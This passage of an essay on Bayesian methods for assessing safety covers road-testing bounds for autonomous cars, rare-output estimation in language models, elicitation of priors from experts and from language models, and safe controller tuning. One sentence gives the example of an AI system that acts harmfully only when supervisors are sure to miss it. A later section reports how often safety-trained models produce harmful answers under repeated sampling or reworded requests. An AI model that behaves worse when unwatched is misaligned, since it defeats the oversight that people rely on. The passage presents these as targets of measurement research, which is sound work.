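The 90% has to lie somewhere between 0 and ε, and it adds least to G if all of it sits at ε, where passing every test is hardest. The other 10% has to lie above ε. Any part of it between ε and p would add to G, so all of it goes above p. It adds most to B just above p, because a car that barely misses the requirement is the unacceptable car most likely to pass every test. The prior therefore has only two points, and the posterior confidence is

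θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With the numbers above, it rises from 0.90 before testing to about 0.957 after 10,000 tests and 0.999 after 50,000. It passes 95% after about 8,300 tests. A classical analysis, which ignores prior beliefs, requires about 30,000 tests for 95% confidence. In that analysis, 95% confidence means that a car with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test.

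The two-point prior is only a way to calculate a floor on confidence, and nobody believes that a car's failure rate must take one of two values. Any prior that gives a 90% chance of meeting the goal leads to at least this much confidence. The floor is zero for any bound stricter than ε, however many tests the car passes, because the assessor never ruled out that the rate is exactly ε.

### From 275 million miles to 69 million

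Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this to road testing in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They took the 2013 fatality rate of American drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as the requirement and supposed that a manufacturer aims to be 100 times safer. They also assumed that a fatality is equally likely on every mile, independently of other miles, and that neither the car nor its surroundings change during the tests.

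A widely cited RAND Corporation study used the classical method and found that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as a human driver. Zhao and colleagues found that an assessor who was already 90% confident that the car met the stricter goal would need only 69 million such miles, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million. The other rows below follow from the same formula.

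| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million |
| 0.8 | 144 million |
| 0.9 | 69 million |
| 0.95 | 0 |

The last row is correct because someone who is 95% sure of the strict goal is at least 95% sure of the looser requirement, and so needs no test driving to reach 95% confidence. The method is therefore conservative only about the parts of the prior that the assessor left open, and it uses θ as given.

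A single death greatly increases the mileage needed to support a fatality rate below 4.12 per billion miles. With no deaths, the formula requires about 186 million miles. With one, Zhao and colleagues found that it requires 3.88 billion, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally probable. The increase occurs because the death moves 90% of the least favourable prior's probability from the goal to the lowest rate the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set this rate at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because even a car with perfect software can lose a tyre on the motorway. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car's rate is higher.

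The figure of 3.88 billion miles thus depends on the lowest possible rate, which no one can measure. If that rate were 10⁻¹² instead, about 2.2 billion miles would be enough. An assessor who treats this limit as a technicality could easily misjudge it by a factor of a thousand.

### New cities, new seasons and incomplete logs

Suppose the car has driven its 69 million miles in one city and the company wants to launch it in another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no new miles. According to Zhao and colleagues, it needs about 19 million fatality-free miles in the new city if the assessor is 99% confident, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident, which is more than twice what the first city required.

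This can happen even though the assessor has more evidence than before. If the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets its goal in the first city and 80% confident that it does no worse in the second, this guarantees only 70% confidence that it meets its goal in the second, because the 10% and 20% doubts may not overlap. The least favourable prior also gives some probability to the car being almost perfect in the first city but slightly too dangerous in the second. Good results from the first city are not evidence against that possibility, and a very long record of them makes it more probable.

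Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, also let the assessor state a separate belief about the new conditions. In their example, a car that has driven through autumn and winter continues into spring and summer in the same city. Difficult situations make up 14% of the scenarios in the cold months and 9% in the warm ones, and they use this difference to justify 90% confidence that the warm months are no worse. The assessor is also 80% confident that the car meets its goal in each season. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace about 120 summer ones, and each additional winter scenario helps less.

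A car's operating records may lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows the car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but a coarse log shows only that it failed. Adding the missing labels later is often hard because a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They found that assessors who try to use coarse logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

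A cautious prior can similarly mislead an analyst who reuses it for a different question. Zhao and colleagues point out that the prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound on the failure rate does not give the highest expected failure rate, so using it to estimate the expected rate gives an answer that is too optimistic.

### Can a perfect record reduce confidence?

The formula treats the tests as independent, but real failures often cluster, for example when a storm causes repeated mistakes or when a first failure corrupts the software's internal state. This can matter a lot. Suppose the assessor in the earlier example instead gives 1% probability to a car that is slightly worse than the limit and whose tests all succeed or fail together because they took place in similar conditions. That car passes all its tests with probability 0.9999, however many there are.

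| Tests passed | Confidence if tests are independent | Confidence with the 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.957 | 0.950 |
| 50,000 | 0.999 | 0.981 |
| 500,000 | above 0.999 | 0.38 |

Confidence eventually collapses because even a car that exactly meets its goal has only a 0.7% chance of passing half a million independent tests. After such a record, the better explanation is that the tests were not independent. Salako and Zhao use a more realistic model in which each outcome depends on the previous one. They also found that good results eventually reduce confidence unless the assessor is confident enough beforehand. In some scenarios, a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a perfect one. They do not reject the independence assumption entirely, because assuming independence sometimes still gives a conservative result.

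Another objection is that manufacturers update their software during testing, so the failure rate may change. The 2019 conference version of the road-testing study, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, argues that a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, may determine the overall failure rate. If the backup stays the same, a constant rate can be a reasonable first approximation. This only partly answers the objection because, as the paper acknowledges, an update also changes which mistakes the backup has to catch. A fatal accident may also force the manufacturer to redesign the car, and the earlier test miles may then no longer apply to the car on sale.

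The hardest objection concerns how to choose θ. Zhao and colleagues would start with earlier systems that passed similar verification and find the fraction that proved free of dangerous faults over long use. They would then lower the figure somewhat in case the comparison is poor. This works best for simple backup systems, which engineers can verify by established methods. There is much less history for the neural networks that recognise pedestrians. Experts also tend to be overconfident. The table of mileages shows that an assessor who says 0.9 but should have said 0.8 accepts the car after less than half the miles it needs.

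Defenders of CBI can answer that every Bayesian analysis depends on its prior, and that here a critic can see the number θ and dispute it. A full prior distribution contains many such numbers, most of which the assessor never considered. This is a good argument for CBI over other priors, but it does not make θ more accurate.

Unlike a training penalty, these calculations leave the car unchanged. They apply probability to one number, the failure rate of a finished system, and the posterior helps a regulator decide whether to allow that system on the road. If the confidence is too low, the company can test for longer or build a different car.

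### Outputs too rare to sample

Road tests record how a car behaves without examining its internal computations. Researchers who have a neural network on their own computers can choose its inputs and read its internal values, so they can estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting failures. With counting alone, 65,536 runs without a failure show only that the rate is below about 1 in 22,000, at 95% confidence.

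*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) calls this problem low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a given model's output has a yes-or-no property on inputs drawn from an exactly specified distribution, when random sampling would almost never find a case. This matters partly because a model may behave badly only in rare circumstances. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of an AI system that acts harmfully only when human supervisors are sure to miss it.

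Wu and Hilton tested their methods on three small language models. These models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and score every token in their vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. The rare event was that a particular target token received the highest score. The inputs were random sequences of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then picked target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

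Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling, in which the researcher draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model fails only on a word that appears in one input in a million. The researcher changes the distribution so that the word appears in one input in ten. Out of 1,000 inputs, about 100 now cause a failure. Each counts as 0.00001 of a failure, because the word was 100,000 times rarer in the original distribution. The total is 0.001 failures in 1,000 inputs, or one in a million, which is the correct rate. In practice nobody knows the trigger in advance, so Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients (how its scores respond to small changes in the input) to find tokens that raise the target's score.

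Importance sampling fails if the search never finds a trigger, so Wu and Hilton also tried to extrapolate from ordinary runs. They recorded the model's internal values just before the output, split each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial records from n runs, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

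All the methods did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation promising, because the probability of some events is easy to estimate even when finding an example is practically impossible. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash, a code designed to be irreversible, nobody could find an input that gives a particular code, but its probability could be estimated by treating the codes as random.

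Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a flaw in this comparison. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero, for which Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. An estimate of zero is also the most dangerous mistake for safety, because it implies that the event cannot happen.

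With an error measure that can handle zeros, the ranking depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. Parulekar and Liu's method fits a distribution to the model's internal values and approaches the rare event in stages. For example, five stages with a probability of one in ten each would give one in 100,000. When overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad, this method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were much worse, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. As with the pump, the shape of the fitted distribution mattered. During tuning, the typical error measure was about five times as high with a bell curve as with a heavier-tailed distribution.

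### Harmful answers from larger models

These experiments used models with at most four layers and events consisting of a single token. Later work studies complete answers from models with billions of weights. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several models trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 such requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model gave 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

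Angell and colleagues estimated such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling needs. They altered the model's internal values to make a less safe version, sampled from that version and corrected for the difference. They also found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how often the model will cause harm in use.

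Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the unsafe version. They pause the original model while it writes many answers at once, copy the unfinished answers that seem to be leading to the rare event, and drop some of the others. They weight each unfinished answer and adjust the weights so that the final estimate is correct on average. For requests about illegal goods, where the true rate was about 0.25%, their average estimate was off by 26%, compared with 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues.

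When an event is very rare, an estimator that is correct on average can still be far off in a single run. In a test on a small story-writing model, Liu and colleagues estimated a probability of 12.4 in a million. One of their best variants averaged 12.9 in a million over 40 runs, but the standard deviation between runs was 20 in a million, so a single run could easily be several times too high or close to zero. That variant was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

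Low-probability estimation does not require an expert opinion about the failure rate, but someone still has to specify the input distribution. Wu and Hilton use random tokens, which are easy to specify but do not resemble what people type. For a deployed model, specifying the distribution requires a judgement about future users, including those who will try to make the model misbehave.

Engineers could also train a network to lower its estimated probability of a rare failure. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, Wu and Hilton note, this is essentially adversarial training, in which engineers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them. An estimate that does not require finding such inputs could reduce failures that nobody has seen. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, produced such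 estimates for simple networks with random weights by calculating how the distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer. The error was below 30% for events 100 times too rare to estimate by sampling with the same amount of computation. Their guarantees do not cover trained networks, whose weights are no longer random.

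## Asking experts about predictions and computing the prior

An engineer can have an informed opinion about a failure rate, which is a single number with a plain meaning. Most statistical models have several parameters that act together, and experts rarely have opinions about each one. In predictive elicitation, the analyst asks the expert only what data they expect to see. Software then searches for a prior on the parameters that produces simulated data matching the expert's answers. In principle, even the braking expert, who has no opinions about a neural network's weights, could specify a prior on them this way.

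### Searching for a prior that fits the answers

Bockting and Bürkner (2025), in *elicito*, present a software package for this search. The analyst first writes down the model, then chooses what to ask about and in what form, usually percentiles. The analyst also picks a family of priors, such as bell curves, and leaves their centres and widths open. These open numbers are the hyperparameters, λ. The software starts from a guess and repeats four steps:

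1. It draws parameter settings from the prior with the current λ (200 at a time by default).
2. It simulates data from each setting, which gives a sample from the prior predictive distribution.
3. It computes from the simulated data the same percentiles that the expert gave, and measures how far apart the two sets are.
4. It changes λ slightly in the direction that reduces the discrepancy.

The total discrepancy is

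L(λ) = Σ wₘ Dₘ(tₘ(λ), t̂ₘ)

where t̂ₘ is the expert's m-th answer, tₘ(λ) is its simulated counterpart, Dₘ measures the distance between them, and wₘ is a weight that the analyst chooses. The fourth step is gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, applied here to the prior.

Gradient descent requires calculating how a small change in λ affects the discrepancy, which is difficult when the discrepancy depends on λ through random draws. For a bell curve, the software can write each draw as centre + width × ε, where ε is random noise that does not depend on λ. Raising the centre then raises every draw by the same amount. This method fails for outcomes such as whether a car hits an obstacle, because a small change in a parameter usually doesn't change the outcome. *elicito* replaces such outcomes with a continuous approximation.

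### Twelve answers for seven unknowns

The package's worked example models an outcome in three groups. The example doesn't specify the outcome, but it could be the wear, in millimetres, on three makes of brake pad. The model has four parameters: the average of the first group (β₀), the differences of the second and third groups from the first (β₁ and β₂), and the standard deviation of the noise (σ). Each β has a bell curve as its prior, with an unknown centre and width, and σ has half a bell curve with an unknown width. These unknown centres and widths are the model's seven hyperparameters.

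The expert gives three percentiles for each group and for R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the groups explain.

| Quantity | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.64 | 1.22 | 1.89 |
| Second group | 0.72 | 1.39 | 2.07 |
| Third group | 0.76 | 1.48 | 2.22 |
| R² | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

The medians nearly determine the centres of the priors, which must be near 1.22 for β₀, 0.17 for β₁ and 0.26 for β₂. The widths are harder to determine, because the spread of outcomes in a group reflects both uncertainty about the group's average and ordinary noise. R² helps to separate the two, and Bockting and Bürkner give it ten times the weight of the other answers. After 600 steps, the simulated percentiles matched the expert's. Five runs with different random seeds reached almost the same priors, although the search had some trouble finding the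 width for β₁.

Independent bell curves may not describe what the expert believes. Bockting, Radev and Bürkner (2024), in *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows*, therefore let the software learn the shape of the joint prior for all parameters. A normalizing flow draws from a standard bell curve and passes each draw through a chain of invertible functions, which a neural network controls. The resulting prior can be skewed, and its parameters can be correlated. Because every function is invertible, the software can still compute the prior's density exactly. The search now adjusts the network's weights instead of seven hyperparameters.

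Because of this freedom, different priors can match the same answers. When Bockting and Bürkner repeated the example with a flow, they kept the expert's answers and added a requirement that the parameters be uncorrelated. All five runs matched the answers and agreed on the centres of the priors, but the widths differed considerably between runs.

### Two priors with the same percentiles

For example, suppose an expert predicts that a new car will stop within 40 metres half the time, with a 5th percentile of 31.8 metres and a 95th of 48.2. These answers fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 metres. In the model, the car has an unknown average stopping distance, and single stops vary around it. The variance of the average and the variance of single stops add up, so the expert's answers determine only their sum, 25. One prior could have a standard deviation of 1.4 metres for the average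 and 4.8 for single stops, and another could swap these values, since 1.4² + 4.8² = 25.

| | Average well known, stops erratic | Average uncertain, stops consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the average | 1.4 m | 4.8 m |
| Standard deviation of single stops | 4.8 m | 1.4 m |
| Predicted 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 31.8, 40, 48.2 m | 31.8, 40, 48.2 m |
| Probability that the average exceeds 45 m, before testing | 0.0002 | 0.15 |
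| The same probability after one stop of 48 m | 0.0006 | 0.96 |

The priors agree on every percentile of a single stopping distance, so asking for more percentiles would not distinguish them. But if a regulator required an average below 45 metres, a single test would be almost enough to fail the car under one prior and hardly any evidence against it under the other.

Also asking the expert how much the stopping distances of the same car typically differ between two stops would help choose between the two priors. The first prior implies a median difference of 4.6 metres and the second 1.3 metres. An engineer who has watched many brake tests could probably say which is closer.

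Bockting and colleagues recommend checking for this problem before interviewing an expert. The analyst picks a prior, simulates the answers of an expert who holds it, and runs the search many times to see whether it keeps finding the same prior. Thirty runs agreed closely for a two-parameter model, but in the three-group model the priors for the group differences varied noticeably between runs. In one version of that test, the simulated expert's uncertainty about β₂ had a standard deviation of 0.8. Other sources of variation gave the outcomes a standard deviation of 3.71, and adding this uncertainty raised it to only 3.79, so percentiles of the outcomes barely reflect the expert's uncertainty.

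In these tests, the simulated expert gave the software the exact correlations between the parameters, which Bockting and colleagues acknowledge is usually too much to ask of a real expert.

They do not regard the lack of a unique prior as a failure, because an expert is unlikely to have one exact prior in mind. The expert can reject implausible candidates, and the analyst can average the rest, giving more weight to those that fit the answers better. The two braking priors fit equally well, so their average would put the probability of an unsafe car at about 0.07 before testing. This average combines two very different beliefs, and in a real search it would depend partly on where the runs started. For a safety decision, it would be more informative to report the worst result among the candidates, as conservative Bayesian inference does for failure rates. However, a few dozen runs may not find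 the worst prior.

### From four parameters to a network

Neither paper tests the method on a neural network. The examples in *elicito* have four parameters, and those of Bockting and colleagues have two or four. They chose simple models to see how the method behaves. The flow that describes the prior has about 200,000 weights, far more than the number of parameters in the models.

Neural networks make the prior harder to compute because the units within a hidden layer are interchangeable. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, and ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. If the layer's nonlinearity is symmetric about zero, as tanh is, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit also leaves the output unchanged. This brings the number of equivalent settings for ten units to about 3.7 billion. A search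 that fits a separate prior to each weight could end at any of that many equivalent priors.

These copies do not affect predictions, since they all describe the same beliefs about functions. But they make it harder to check the result by comparing several runs. Two runs may assign completely different priors to every weight because their units are numbered differently, or because they encode different beliefs about how the car should behave. The analyst cannot tell which from the weights, so the comparison has to use outputs.

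The prior also has to cover inputs that nobody asked about. Suppose the expert states how hard a car should brake when an obstacle is 10, 20 or 30 metres away. In a straight-line model, these answers also determine the predictions at 15 metres, but a flexible network can match all three and still make strange predictions between them. The answers also don't tell us whether a mistake at 10 metres should make us suspect one at 20. This is the same problem as in the braking example above, but with different distances instead of repeated stops.

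The analyst could reduce the number of unknowns by having several priors share a hyperparameter, which *elicito* allows. A network with a thousand weights could then have one common prior width, which the expert's answers might well determine. But that width only controls how much the network's outputs vary overall, so it cannot express a rule about pedestrians. A prior flexible enough to express the rule needs many more answers than most experts would have the patience to give.

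### Language models as experts

Several groups have asked language models for priors instead of people, who tire of answering questions. Most of this work asks directly about the parameters of simple linear models. A linear model multiplies each feature, such as a patient's age or the water content of concrete, by a coefficient and adds up the results, so each coefficient has a meaning that a language model can relate to what it has learned.

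In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) had a model rephrase a task description 100 ways. They used each version to ask for a best guess and a standard deviation for every coefficient, then mixed the 100 resulting bell curves into one prior. They tested it on a private dataset for detecting urinary tract infections in people with dementia from home sensor data. The prior gave good accuracy after about 15 labelled examples, more than six months earlier in the study than an uninformative prior did.

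Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, instead used one long prompt to tell the model to act as an expert in the field, propose at least two sets of priors, justify each number and state its confidence in each set. They tested three models on heart disease and concrete strength. All three got the direction of the effects right but had more trouble with the sizes. For heart disease, all three gave higher confidence to their narrower set of priors (60% to 65%), but for two of them the wider set fitted the data better. None of the priors improved predictions significantly, which Riegler and colleagues expected because both datasets were large enough to outweigh a prior.

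A language model can also translate a person's stated belief into a prior. In an example from *LLM-BI* (Huang, 2025), a user strongly believes that a slope is positive, guesses 1.5 or 2, and considers a value above 10 very unlikely. Google's Gemini 2.5 turned this into a bell curve with centre 2 and standard deviation 1. In an earlier run it had chosen an exponential distribution with mean 2. Huang considers both appropriate, and with 100 data points the choice hardly affected the result. But the exponential gives a slope above 10 a probability of 0.7%, while the bell curve gives it less than one in a trillion. The bell curve also gives a negative slope a probability of 2.3%, despite the user's strong belief. As with the pump's failure rate, the choice of curve matters most far from the best guess.

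### How much the suggested priors help

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, compared the accuracy of such priors with that of estimates from small samples. They asked six models about statistics unlikely to appear in any text, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The priors were about as accurate as an estimate from five randomly sampled people or companies. Such priors can still be useful, because combining one model's priors with five real samples gave a result closer to the truth than using a flat prior in about 70% of cases.

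The apparent benefit of an elicited prior depends heavily on which prior it is compared with. A flat or very wide prior is easy to beat, but statisticians have better defaults that centre every coefficient on zero and let the data determine the width. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) compared both kinds of default with priors from language models. On a diabetes dataset with 20 training examples, Claude Opus 4.7's prior reduced prediction error by 13% compared with a fixed standard normal prior, but by only 0.8% compared with the best classical prior.

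Another test used home sales in New York from May and June 2026, which were too recent for the model to have memorised. With 20 examples, a small Gemini model's prior reduced error by 5.8% compared with the best classical alternative, but the advantage was gone by 100 examples. Across 18 further problems, selected by a rule fixed in advance, the priors clearly reduced error on six, by 1.7% to 7.4%. They increased error on four, by 8.8% to 57%. Most of these results come from the small Gemini model, so a stronger one might do better.

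The stated uncertainty is the weakest part of a language model's predictions. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for 95% ranges for health, personality and labour statistics. The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, but longer reasoning did not consistently help. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models predicted the performance of algorithms, and seven gave ranges that contained the true value less often than random ranges did. Those ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the real confidence intervals, but often in the wrong place.

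Hobor and colleagues largely repaired the coverage afterwards with conformal prediction. They set aside 30% of the questions and measured how far the true answers lay from each model's estimates, in multiples of the model's stated width. If the true answer lies within three widths of the estimate in 95% of those cases, then a new estimate of 20% with a stated range 4 points wide becomes 20% plus or minus 12 points. Like calibration questions for human experts, this method requires known answers to questions of the same kind, which are hard to find when the harm has never happened.

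Zou and Liu recommend keeping a model's best guess, ignoring its stated uncertainty, and using the training data to choose the width of the prior. If the guess conflicts with the data, the prior becomes wide and loses influence. In a test with deliberately random coefficients, bad guesses did about a quarter as much harm with this method as with the model's own widths. The method offers less protection against dangers too rare to appear in the data.

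### Twenty answers with the same mistake

Repeated answers from a language model are not independent expert opinions. Zou and Liu found that errors were almost identical across repeated answers, rephrased prompts and models from different companies, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. Treating them as 20 independent experts would divide the variance by 20, making the prior about 4.5 times too narrow and centred on the same wrong value. Mixing the distributions, as Capstick and colleagues do, avoids this false precision. So does the pooling rule that Huang (2025) proposes for several AI agents in *LLM-Prior*, because its weights add up to one.

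Much of the shared error arose because the models tended to report how each feature relates to the outcome on its own. A coefficient instead describes the effect of one feature while the others stay fixed. For example, houses with more rooms cost more largely because they are bigger, so an extra room may add little to the price if the floor area stays the same. In the California housing data, this confusion accounted for 97% of the squared error in the models' guesses.

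When Zou and Liu also removed the names and descriptions of the features, Claude Opus 4.7 gave every coefficient the same standard normal prior. A neural network's weights have no names, so a language model asked about them directly would have no more information than a human expert. It could instead answer thousands of questions about the network's outputs, which would supply the many answers that predictive elicitation needs. If those answers shared the same errors, however, the search would build the errors into the prior, and checking whether repeated answers agree would not reveal them.

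## Tuning a machine safely under an assumed prior

In predictive elicitation, software computes a prior from what an expert expects to see. Engineers who tune machines usually assume a standard prior instead, and some use it to decide which experiments they can safely run. For example, a drone's controller, the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands, may have a setting for how strongly to correct a tilt. Nobody can calculate the best value in advance, so the engineer picks one, flies the drone, scores the flight and tries another. Every flight takes time, and a bad setting can crash the drone.

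Bayesian optimisation automates this search. The software starts with a prior over the unknown function that links settings to scores, updates it after each flight and uses the posterior to pick the next setting. In safe Bayesian optimisation, every setting it tries must also score above a threshold. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) tested a version of this method on a quadrotor. They measured safety separately from performance, because a controller that follows its path well on average can still exceed the motors' limits.

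The engineer chooses the threshold, but any belief about whether an untried setting will satisfy it depends on the prior.

### A prior over functions

Most of this work uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a bell curve. To specify one, the engineer chooses a mean function, which gives the expected value at each input, and a kernel, which gives the covariance between the values at any two inputs. A common kernel is

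k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

With this kernel, every value has a prior standard deviation of 1, and nearby settings have similar scores. The length scale ℓ controls how quickly the correlation between scores falls as settings get farther apart. If ℓ is 10 units, the scores of two settings have a correlation of 0.98 when the settings are 2 units apart and 0.14 when they are 20 units apart.

Suppose the prior mean is zero and the drone's starting setting scores exactly 1. For another setting whose correlation with the first is ρ, the posterior mean is ρ and the posterior standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²). The prediction is almost certain close to the start and returns to the prior far away.

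Engineers rarely use their knowledge to set the prior mean. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 papers that tuned real hardware with Bayesian optimisation, and only three reported a prior mean other than zero or a constant. Engineers more often use their knowledge to choose which settings to search and where to start. A few have built it into the kernel, and in one case a kernel based on simulations reduced the search from 50 parameters to two.

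### How SafeOpt expands the safe set

The best-known safe method is SafeOpt, which dates from 2015. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe it as a loop:

1. The engineer supplies a safety threshold h and at least one setting that is known to be safe, often from a simulation.
2. The software computes a confidence band, μ(x) ± βσ(x), where μ and σ are the posterior mean and standard deviation at setting x. The band can only shrink from one round to the next.
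3. It adds a new setting x′ to the safe set if, for some safe setting x, the bottom of the band at x minus L × |x − x′| is still at least h. Here L is a Lipschitz bound, the most that the score can change per unit of the setting.
4. Within the safe set, it looks for settings that might be the best and for settings that might, if they score well, prove further settings safe.
5. It tries whichever of these has the widest band, records the score and returns to step 2.

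Some popular versions for robots skip the Lipschitz bound and treat a setting as safe when the bottom of the band at that setting is above h. If h is 0 in the drone example, this rule allows settings within ℓ × √ln(1 + 1/β²) of the starting setting, which is 4.7 units for β = 2 and 3.2 units for β = 3.

SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting as long as the true function stays inside the band at every setting and in every round. Theorists have proved that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ if

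β = B + (R/√λ) × √(2 ln(D/δ))

R describes the size of the measurement noise, which an engineer can estimate by repeating a flight with the same setting. λ is the noise variance the engineer enters into the model. D is a number the software computes from the kernel and the settings tried so far. B is an upper bound on the norm of the unknown function.

SafeOpt needs a band that covers the score at all settings at once, for the one function that describes this drone. A β of 2 does not guarantee this, because it gives the familiar 95% interval, which covers the score at a single setting, averaged over functions drawn from the prior.

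### What the norm measures

The kernel defines a set of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Roughly, it contains every function that one can build by adding up bumps shaped like the kernel, each centred on some setting and with a positive or negative height. For bumps with heights αᵢ at settings xᵢ, the norm is given by

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. The norm is larger for functions that take large values or that change quickly relative to the length scale. With ℓ = 10, a score that drops from 1 to −1 over 20 units has a norm of at least 1.5. If the same drop takes only 2 units, the norm is at least 10. With ℓ = 20, the steeper drop would have a norm of at least 20, although the drone would behave the same way.

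Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways to express the norm, including one that treats it as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation. These formulas help explain what makes a norm large, but an engineer cannot use any of them to calculate the norm from realistic knowledge of a machine. Data give only a lower bound. Two flights can show that the norm is at least 10, but it would be much larger if the function had a narrow spike between any two tested settings.

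Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers cannot currently bound the norm reliably from established knowledge. Newer methods still often assume that the norm is known. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), for example, allows for more kinds of measurement noise but still makes this assumption.

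The norm bound contradicts the prior. A function drawn from a Gaussian process with this kernel has an infinite norm with probability one, so someone who believed the prior would give SafeOpt's central assumption a probability of zero, which no data could raise. SafeOpt uses the Gaussian process only to calculate the band, and its safety depends on the bound B, a separate belief that nobody knows how to elicit.

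### 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000

According to Fiedler and colleagues, every SafeOpt implementation they knew of avoided the problem by setting β to a convenient constant. To see whether this was dangerous, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, with 20 trials per run. They set δ to 0.01, so under the theory, at most 1% of runs on any function should include an unsafe trial.

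| Choice of band | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Norm understated as 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| True norm, 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% |
| Norm overstated as 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% |

With the rule of thumb β = 2, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings in 2,862 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function. The average across functions was about one run in 25, but this can mislead an engineer with one drone, who can't know whether its function is one of the bad ones. With the understated norm, the average failure rate was 0.86%, below the permitted 1%, but 1,338 of the 10,000 runs on one function were unsafe.

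Overstating the norm prevented accidents, but it often prevented tuning too. In the drone example, β equals B when there is no noise, so a bound of 2.5 lets the software move 3.9 units from the start, a bound of 10 allows 1.0 unit, and a bound of 20 allows 0.5. If the grid of settings that SafeOpt searches has steps of 0.8 units, then with a bound of 20 it has no new setting to try. Advice to "choose a cautious value" is also hard to follow, because an engineer can't tell whether 20 is cautious or reckless for a particular drone.

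Knowing the true norm does not guarantee safety if the kernel is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale four times too long, roughly a tenth of the runs were unsafe. They report 12.57% for all runs and 9.43% for the worst function, which cannot both be right. In the drone example, the same mistake would let the software move four times as far from the start.

Stenger and colleagues found that most applications still set β to a constant such as 2 or 3. They mention a team that tuned an autonomous racing car and reported safety violations caused by poorly chosen kernel parameters. They add that such constants can still produce usefully cautious behaviour, and engineers have tuned many robots successfully this way. A constant seems reasonable for a machine that can survive a few bad trials, but engineers would have to find a good one by trial and error, which could be unsafe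 for a machine that cannot.

### Estimating the norm from trials

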